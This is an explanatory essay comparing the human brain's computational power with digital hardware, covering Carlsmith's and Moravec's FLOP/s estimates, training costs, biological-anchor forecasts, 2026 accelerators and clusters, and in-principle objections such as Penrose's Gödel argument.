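# Whether Digital Hardware Can Match the Usefulness of a Human Brain

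## What matching a brain means

People compare computers with the human brain by how many operations each performs per second, or by how well each does the things people need done. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. The supercomputer behind the United Kingdom's weather forecasts performs around 60 quadrillion (6 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, according to the Met Office's *A year of cloud-powered weather forecasting*. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that a person doing sums by hand performs less than one calculation per second. Even at one per second, a person would need about 1.9 billion years to do what the supercomputer does in one second.

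Yet the weather machine, as it stands, can't answer a letter, teach a class or change a tyre. Speed isn't enough even for forecasting. Erin Chapple, an executive at Microsoft, the Met Office's partner in running the system, said that "compute power alone does not deliver better forecasts"; they also require validated models, good observations and dependable procedures. More speed wouldn't help the machine answer a letter either. LineShine, the Chinese computer at the head of the June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026), reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on a standard test, and it too does only what it is programmed to do. Most of what is missing is software. A language model running on processors like these could draft the letter, but changing the tyre would also require hands.

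### Brains, chips and networks

A human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another. A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths, which is a large part of how a brain learns.

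A digital computer's throughput is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations, regardless of how long they take.

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights are roughly comparable to the strengths of synapses. A computer sets them in training, when it runs the network on a great many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the output. Inference is running the trained network to do a task. A large language model is a network trained first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions.

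Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it once (inference). Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that classifies images. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. A computer that can run a network may therefore be far too small to train it. But training happens only once, so after the network has labeled a billion pictures, running it has taken about as much computation in total as training it did.

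### Three senses of matching

Equal throughput is the easiest claim to state, but it depends on what counts as an operation in a brain. If only the sums a person does on paper count, the weather machine is more than sixteen orders of magnitude faster. If we instead count the arithmetic needed to imitate the signals between neurons, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which makes the machine about sixty times faster.

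A computer's throughput is also hard to state as a single number if the machine is specialised, because it depends on the task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Moravec credited Deep Blue with about 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) when it played chess. On other tasks it ran at about 1,000 MIPS, roughly 3,000 times slower.

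Two systems can perform a task equally well even if they work differently inside. Carlsmith defines performing a task as implementing a specified type of relationship between a set of inputs and a set of outputs. The specification can include a standard and a time limit. One of his examples is reading an English description of a complex software problem and outputting code that solves it within an hour. Another is reading a randomly selected paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review about as good as an average peer reviewer's. He also includes solving new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours, with answers that would earn a perfect score.

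The definition deliberately doesn't require a machine to work the way a brain does or to be conscious. Where a task requires a body, Carlsmith counts only the brain's part in it. The standard is a generic human brain, not an imaginary one at peak human level in every field at once.

He also separates "enough" from "equivalent". If a town with a steel bridge wants to build another from bricks, an engineer can work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but that doesn't show that 100,000 is the minimum. Nor is it clear what it means to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until someone says what the comparison is for. Similarly, estimates of brain computation at best give an amount that would be enough if someone had the right software.

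Equal usefulness also requires performing the full range of tasks people need done, reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using. Slate's *How Much Can Your Brain Actually Process?* noted in 2016 that calculator watches beat the best mathematicians at arithmetic, while the best robots couldn't match a three-year-old at tying shoelaces. The example is a decade old, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Matching the brain at chess with a given number of MIPS doesn't show that the same number would be enough to match it at everything else. Moravec depicted this unevenness as a landscape that growing computer power floods from the bottom up, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

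Reliability matters because real jobs have many steps. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without error only 36% of the time, if errors are independent and nobody catches them. At 99% per step the figure is 82%. A test of single steps could make the two systems look almost the same.

A human brain is also useful because it learns on the job. After six months, an employee knows the customers, the old mistakes and which manual is wrong. An hour-long software problem doesn't measure this. A definition of task performance could cover such learning if the inputs ran over half a year, but tests seldom run that long. Physical action is a further requirement, since a plumber's diagnosis is worth little without the repair.

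Hardware that matches a brain in every other respect can still be too expensive to be useful. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec asked why anyone would use one to imitate a person when people were plentiful and cheap. He thought machines with humanlike performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, say when their "brains" cost about $1,000. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by the forecasting group AI Impacts, allows far more. It counts hardware as human-level when it performs as many computations as a brain at no greater cost. For a human wage of roughly $100 an hour and hardware that lasts three years, it sets the limit at $2.6 million. That figure assumes the machine works every hour of the three years. At 2,000 paid hours a year, the same wage would justify only $600,000.

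### The forecast from hardware

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known attempts to use throughput to predict when computers would match the human brain. Their argument, without the numbers, is as follows.

1. Matching what a brain does takes a certain amount of computing power.
2. The price of computing power falls at a rate one can read off past data.
3. So that amount will become affordable around a certain date.
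4. Around that date, machines will do what brains do.

In Moravec's version of the argument, cheap machines would have the hardware in the 2020s. The first three steps concern only hardware, so someone could accept them and still reject the fourth, because hardware does nothing without software. Carlsmith calls this a basic objection and notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both saw it. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software. Włodzisław Duch, a computational intelligence researcher who commented on Moravec's essay, considered both speed and the right structure necessary. He cited the Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and wrote that "not much came out of it".

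In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) states the missing premise, that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. As evidence, he says that from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets per machine fell as fast as prices, and the field stalled. After 1990, the power available to a single program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

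Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, objected that many AI researchers had avoided the fields where progress had tracked speed, such as chess and speech recognition, because they thought speed was the limit there. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Progress in the speed-limited fields is no evidence about these other problems.

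Moravec answered that the pioneers had captured only the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needs vast computing power as well as vast knowledge. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had enormous machines, but held that "under current circumstances" computing power determined the rate of progress. In a small model he offered, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach full AI in year 20, when the workstations become powerful enough. If half of them lose their jobs and the savings double the computing power of the rest, the date moves to year 19. With ten researchers and ten supercomputers it is year 14, though Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the discoveries in time. That doubt is central because the model assumes that the software is ready on the day the hardware is. Hanson replied that the model needed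 a term for how many trials the discoveries take and how researchers and machines combine to produce them.

Hanson's criticism holds against the argument as Moravec made it. But the reply has become stronger since then because, as Carlsmith points out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Faster computers did little to improve AI programs when programmers wrote them by hand, but now they help to produce the programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists computing power as one of three drivers of progress, along with algorithms and data, and estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. It is still unclear which abilities come from which training, and this can't be determined from hardware prices.

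### Trading software for hardware

Grace (2015) considered what might happen once large projects could afford as much computation as a brain uses. If the brain relies on easy algorithmic ideas, something like human-level AI might follow immediately. At the other extreme, the hardware might be nearly irrelevant. Most possibilities lie between these two, because software and hardware can partly substitute for each other.

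AI Impacts calls software human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and notes that better hardware can compensate for worse software, and vice versa. Effective computing power is roughly hardware throughput times software efficiency, with the brain's efficiency set at 1. To do the same work as the brain, software that is one-hundredth as efficient needs a hundred times the brain's throughput, while software that is ten times as efficient needs only a tenth of it.

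Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a constant *k* times the logarithm of training computation, plus a term *b* for the quality of the algorithms. It estimates that *b* rises by 0.297 a year and that *k* is 0.168, so the training computation needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for this yearly factor. Over three years, that range compounds to between 8-fold and 216-fold, so a claim that an ability needs a certain amount of hardware goes out of date quickly.

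The exchange rate between software and hardware isn't constant, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate that software gains over ten years were 22,000-fold with the 32-fold gain that Moore's law (a doubling of chip capacity every two years) would bring. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the software gain could be only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware. At 2023 levels of computation, 72% of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that processes text step by step, with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Software efficiency in the rough formula therefore depends on how much hardware there is. Getting the full benefit of better algorithms took both a large computer and the invention of the transformer.

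### Ever and now

"Digital hardware can match a brain" may mean that some possible program on some possible computer would do it, or that a machine on sale today does. Carlsmith assumes that such a program is possible, which most scientists accept and some dispute, and asks only how much computing power would be enough. He warns that even if his estimates are right, they don't imply that such systems will arrive soon. Getting from a possible program to a working product depends on what he calls findability, which is whether any training process or engineering effort that people can carry out would create the program.

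A machine that does a task today proves that digital hardware can do it, but a failure today proves very little about what hardware could ever do, since the fault may lie in the software, the training data or the budget. Sceptics are wrong to treat a current failure as a permanent limit, and enthusiasts are wrong to treat a sufficient FLOP/s figure as a sign that a working system exists or soon will.

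A fair comparison also has to give the human and the machine equivalent training and tools. The reviewer for *Nature* has had decades of schooling, and she has a computer, a library and colleagues. A newborn's brain has the neurons but couldn't review a paper. The newborn corresponds to a computer with a learning procedure and no training, the schooled adult to a trained model, and the adult at her desk to a trained model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A comparison that gives tools to only one side understates what the other can do. Copying has no human counterpart. Every copy of a trained program is, in Moravec's phrase, "born" fully educated, while each new reviewer has to go through school.

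Someone who wants to judge the matter can take the checks in this order, from what hardware could do towards what machines now do and at what price:

1. Estimate the throughput that would be enough for a brain's work, and compare it with that of today's chips.
2. Ask whether anything in principle bars a digital machine from doing what a brain does.
3. See whether the architecture of chips or networks wastes the throughput they have on paper.
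4. Compare how much data or practice a machine and a person need to reach the same skill.
5. Find out whether the machine goes on learning during use without losing what it knew.
6. Test it in the physical world, where the task calls for a body.
7. Measure how often it completes real jobs to the standard that the people who need them would accept.
8. Add up what each finished task costs, including failed attempts and the human time spent on checking.

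## The brain's processing power and today's chips

Engineers design a chip to perform a known number of operations per second, but people have to infer the brain's throughput from indirect evidence. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating it. The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's signalling. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up from the computation they use to do it. The limit method calculates the most computation the brain's energy supply could support. The communication method starts from how much information neurons pass to one another.

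### Counting spikes

The mechanistic method is based on the premise that a process inside a neuron affects what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

The basic calculation multiplies the number of synapses in a human brain (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by the average number of spikes each receives per second (0.1 to 1) and by the FLOP needed to imitate each spike (1 to 100).

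- Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Middling values (3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes a second, 10 FLOP per spike) give about 10¹⁵.

Many older estimates of the brain's processing power assumed that each neuron fires about 100 spikes a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that rate across all its neurons. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does. Correcting the firing rate lowers some of the older estimates about a hundredfold.

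The number of FLOP needed per spike is less certain. The low estimate of 1 FLOP is based on modeling a spike as a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. In a real synapse, the effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one published estimate is that imitating this takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith used 100 to cover this and to allow for anything else the simple model misses.

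The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. This may take as much computation as simulating the synapses, even though the brain has a thousand to ten thousand times fewer neurons, because a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, while a typical synapse receives less than one spike per second. The integrate-and-fire model, which adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ for a brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of different ions through the cell membrane, takes about a million per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for a brain. Carlsmith's range for this part is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The low end applies if even simpler arithmetic or coarser time steps would be enough.

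Learning may add surprisingly little to the computation needed to match the brain. In gradient descent, the usual way to train an artificial network, working out how to adjust the weights takes about as much computation as running the network, so learning roughly doubles the total. Some learning rules require far more, but Carlsmith had not yet heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

Nobody has confirmed these estimates on a complete nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that models had by then reproduced specific behaviours, and they calculate that a worm's nervous system fits easily on one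 modern graphics processor. The obstacle is therefore that researchers don't know enough about how the worm's neurons respond, rather than a shortage of FLOP/s. The same ignorance makes it hard to say which details an estimate for the human brain can safely omit.

### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method does not require knowing what goes on inside neurons. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) applied it to the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections would therefore take 100 million instructions, and repeating them ten times a second would take 1,000 MIPS.

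Moravec then scaled up by volume, taking the brain to be about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Scaling by the number of neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his answer, because by his figures the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, a ratio of only 1,000.

Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate of the brain's processing power. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, yet its 3 million MIPS at chess is only about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec called that plausible, but he had no separate measurement of it, so the comparison gives his estimate little support.

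His estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too little to simulate one. He was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at once without imitating any of them. A programmer can write such a program for the retina because its function is well understood and its signals flow almost entirely one way. For most of the cortex, neuroscientists don't know what the program would have to do.

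That is largely why Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight. He considers estimates from the visual cortex weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low, and he puts even less trust in the higher numbers suggested by some recent neural-network models of retinal cells. Other researchers have scaled up from engineered systems. Eric Drexler, who studies the long-term prospects of technology, compared networks for image recognition, speech recognition and translation with the brain functions they resemble, and concluded in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough.

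### Energy and communication

The limit method sets a ceiling on the brain's processing power. According to Landauer's principle, a result from the physics of heat, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A published estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Carlsmith cites, is higher, at 1.6 × 10²², because it uses an energy per bit less than half the correct value.

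Converting erased bits into FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP's worth of work it does. If so, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is also the upper limit on its throughput. One reason the method isn't conclusive is that operations that erase nothing are, in principle, exempt from the limit. Carlsmith still thinks that matching the brain is unlikely to require more FLOP/s than this, partly because several experts he consulted were confident that it doesn't.

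The brain almost certainly works far below this ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors leaves between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, close to the mechanistic range. The agreement is loose, since a bit that a synapse passes along isn't equivalent to a FLOP.

For the communication method, Carlsmith cites an AI Impacts estimate that the brain handles 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). This measure of communication is roughly the number of times per second that a signal crosses from one point in a network to another. In the few computers AI Impacts compared, each trillion FLOP/s corresponded to about 1.7 billion TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect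 the same ratio in the brain, and Carlsmith hadn't vetted the estimate.

### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. "More likely than not" allows for an almost 50% chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too little, so people who quote that figure as the brain's speed claim much more than he did.

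He calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations that readers should treat as tentative. His training is in philosophy. The experts he interviewed weren't a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect low computing requirements.

His deeper worry is about neuroscience itself. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, which no one can do with a brain. The methods found interesting structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. If these methods miss how a simple chip is organised, they may also miss something in the brain that takes a lot of computation. Faced with such ignorance, some scientists start from simple models that have had some success and add detail when the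 evidence requires it, which tends to produce low estimates. Others start from the full complexity of the cell and want proof before they leave anything out, which tends to produce high estimates from the same data.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The widest range comes from work on whole-brain emulation, which has a stricter goal than matching a person's performance. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that this would require 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on that level. Carlsmith quotes a more detailed level from the same roadmap that would require far more.

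| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

An informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation suggested that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spikes and metabolism, which would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. The people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample.

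Simulations with the same level of biological detail can require different amounts of computation. One that updates 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond performs 10¹⁸ updates a second. One that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives performs at most 10¹⁵ a second at Carlsmith's firing rates. Zanichelli and colleagues find that simulating synapses in this event-driven way cuts the computation required for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude. The method works less well in densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once, because keeping track of the events then takes a lot of computation.

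A single neuron may also do more than the simple models represent. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron at each millisecond. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the neuron model. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per simulated millisecond. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell and about 2 × 10²¹ for 100 billion cells, roughly two million times what the integrate-and-fire model requires.

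He treats the result as suggestive but not strong evidence. It came from one study, unpublished at the time, and a more thorough search might find a smaller network that predicts the cell just as well. The network also had to reproduce the exact voltage and timing of spikes, which may matter little to what the brain accomplishes. And even if predicting a system takes a powerful computer, the system can't necessarily do that computer's work. Forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, for example, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs. The brain's energy limit supports this last point. If a brain really performed 2 × 10²¹ operations a second and each erased only four bits, the erasures alone would take more than the brain's 20 watts.

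There is also an argument that a neuron's branches, its dendrites, add only modestly to the computation required. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether the total is high enough to fire takes perhaps 10 more. Now suppose that ten branches each add up 100 inputs and process the total before passing it on. The computation rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP, although the neuron can do more interesting things. Because a dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, the increase is at most about elevenfold. Dendrites would add more computation if a computer had to recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived.

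Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, used a different method and arrived at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They simulated small spherical clusters, often of only ten neurons, and proposed that the brain stores information in the long, repeating firing patterns that such clusters produce. By their account, the brain reaches up to 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. This is very hard to reconcile with the estimate by Laughlin and colleagues, which implies an efficiency of at most 0.001%. Without a way to test whether real brains store information like this, the figure isn't a strong reason to depart far from Carlsmith's range.

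### Ten bits a second

The brain looks very slow when measured by its output. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English text is so predictable. Other skilled activities give similar rates. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second.

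This doesn't contradict an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because a short answer can take a lot of computation. A chess player choosing among about thirty legal moves conveys roughly 5 bits with each move, but Deep Blue needed an enormous search to choose well. For the same reason, producing 10 bits a second isn't enough for a machine to match a person. Language models already write faster than anyone types, but their usefulness depends on the quality of the text.

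### What chips and clusters deliver

In 2020, when Carlsmith published his estimates, an Nvidia V100 processor cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That equalled Moravec's figure for the brain and was a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess. Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators entered volume production in 2026. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reports the manufacturer's specification as about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per accelerator, fifty times Carlsmith's best guess.

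The specification overstates the chip's useful speed. It applies to 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values, whereas Carlsmith guessed that imitating a synapse would take 8 bits. It also assumes "sparse" data, which lets the chip skip many multiplications by zero. And chips rarely run at their peak, since they spend time waiting for data from memory. To allow for such losses, Sharma assumes 10¹² FLOP per joule of electricity in real use. An accelerator that draws about 2 kilowatts would then sustain about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or twice Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

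Clusters are several orders of magnitude larger. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors and which has a theoretical throughput of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and AI, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first among operational AI data centres, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts. At Sharma's figure for efficiency, that much power would sustain about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

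| Hardware | FLOP/s | Brains, at 10¹⁵ each | Brains, at 10¹⁷ each | Brains, at 10²¹ each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin accelerator, sustained | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| One Rubin accelerator, specification | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Colossus (100,000 H100s), theoretical | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Colossus 2, sustained | 10²¹ | 1 million | 10,000 | 1 |

Whether a single chip has enough throughput to match one brain depends entirely on which estimate of the brain's processing power is right. The choice of estimate hardly matters for the largest cluster of 2026, which would fall short only if matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the probability of that below 10%.

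Researchers have already used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate a network on the scale of a human brain, with simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a more detailed version, with five compartments per neuron, would fit on a cluster like Colossus if the connections between its chips were fast enough. Such a simulation still wouldn't be useful as a colleague, because nobody knows the correct strengths of a human brain's synapses. The version they assessed also has no long-term learning, so it couldn't form new memories.

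### A lifetime of computation

Adults acquire their skills over years of learning, so it is natural to compare the computation used to train a model with the computation a brain performs over those years. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. A cluster that sustained 10²¹ FLOP/s would do the same amount in about a quarter of an hour.

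Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime, so training GPT-4 took about 20 lifetimes of brain computation and training Grok 4 took about 500. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the figures fall to about a fifth of a lifetime for GPT-4 and five lifetimes for Grok 4. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime is about 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than was used to train either model.

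If Carlsmith's best guess is about right, the companies that train these models can now supply at least as much raw computation as a human brain uses while growing up. Neither model learned to do everything a thirty-year-old can, so the difference would have to come from something other than the amount of computation, possibly the learning method, the kind of data, or the lack of a body to practise with.

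The comparison may also leave out part of the human's training, because evolution has already shaped a baby's brain. It is hard to say how much this contributes. Moravec pointed out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while he estimated that the brain's synapses store 100 million megabytes, or nearly 10¹⁵ bits. So genes can't specify each synapse, but they could still specify a very good way of learning, and evolution may have needed vastly more computation to find it than a brain performs in a lifetime.

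10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a machine that matches an adult if someone had a learning procedure as good as the brain's and suitable experience to train it on, but the comparison doesn't show that it is enough without them. Using 500 lifetimes of computation also doesn't give a model 500 times a person's education. Much of a brain's work goes into seeing and moving, whereas a language model may train on far more text than anyone could read.

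### Biological anchors

Carlsmith concentrated on FLOP/s largely because Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, needed brain estimates in that unit. Moravec had asked when a computer that could run a brain's worth of software would become cheap, whereas Cotra asked when someone could afford to train the software. In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), she tries to forecast transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She uses several biological quantities, or anchors, as guesses at how much computation training would take.

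The lifetime anchor, the comparison just made, is about 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the history of life that led to humans. Cotra put it at around 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her anchors between these two start from a network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain. The FLOP needed to train the network is the FLOP needed to run it for one second, multiplied by the number of training examples and the length of each example in seconds.

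The result is sensitive to how long each example lasts and to the estimate of the brain's speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a network takes 10¹⁵ FLOP to run for a second and needs 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP. If it takes a day to tell whether the network did well, each example lasts 86,400 seconds and training takes almost 10³³ FLOP. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed affects the result twice, because a larger network usually needs more examples as well as more computation for each. A tenfold error in his estimate therefore leads to a more than tenfold error in the computation needed for training.

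Cotra combined the anchors by giving each a probability, with only 5% on the lifetime anchor, and projected how hardware prices, algorithms and spending would change. Her median date was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. Her method improves on the older forecasts because it estimates the computation needed to produce the software, whereas Moravec assumed the software would be ready on time. But the estimate depends on assumptions about how learning works that brain measurements can't settle. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training runs have already passed the lifetime anchor, but Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is still more than fourteen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

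## Whether anything in principle rules it out

No amount of throughput would help if the brain does something no digital computer can do. Physicists, philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have offered reasons to think it does. The opposing argument has three premises, and stating them makes it easier to see where each objection applies.

1. The physical premise: the brain is a physical system, and what a person does results from physical processes in the brain and the rest of the body.
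2. The computability premise: a digital computer can calculate the brain's responses to its inputs, to whatever precision the brain's own noise allows.
3. The behavioural premise: a system's usefulness depends on what it does, whatever its material and whether or not it is conscious.

If all three are true, some program on some digital computer would perform tasks as well as a human brain. The argument doesn't establish what that program is, how big the computer must be or what it would cost to run.

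Someone who thinks an immaterial soul guides the brain would deny the physical premise, but the best-known objectors accept it. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies the computability premise, as do Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who wrote a book against human-level AI. The physiologist Dennis Bray, in *Nature* in 2012, denies it only for a full copy of a brain. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the idea that people could write the program as a set of rules. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that thinking is a form of computation, but deny that anyone could find the program by learning from data. The philosopher John Searle thought a program could behave like a person without understanding anything, which matters here only if the behavioural premise is false.

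The computability premise requires only that computers can model the brain, not that the brain is itself a computer. The Met Office's supercomputer, for example, calculates what the atmosphere will do even though the atmosphere doesn't compute. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a defence of the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, disputes that neural systems literally compute but accepts computational models as a way of studying them.

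### Gödel's theorem and quantum effects

Penrose's argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any system of axioms and rules, *F*, that a machine could apply and that covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove this statement". If *F* is consistent, *G* is true and *F* can't prove it.

Suppose that a mathematician's insight comes from an algorithm, and let *F* be the system that corresponds to it. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning to see that *G*, which *F* can't prove, is true. Penrose concludes that her insight goes beyond *F* and, since *F* could correspond to any algorithm, beyond all algorithms.

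The weak step is the claim that she can see *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove that much too. To go further, she would have to know that the algorithm behind her own thinking never leads to a contradiction. That algorithm would be as complicated as a brain, and mathematicians make mistakes. Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it at this step. Even if the argument worked, it would show that people can recognise certain truths that a given algorithm can't prove, which has little to do with useful work such as answering letters or diagnosing a boiler fault.

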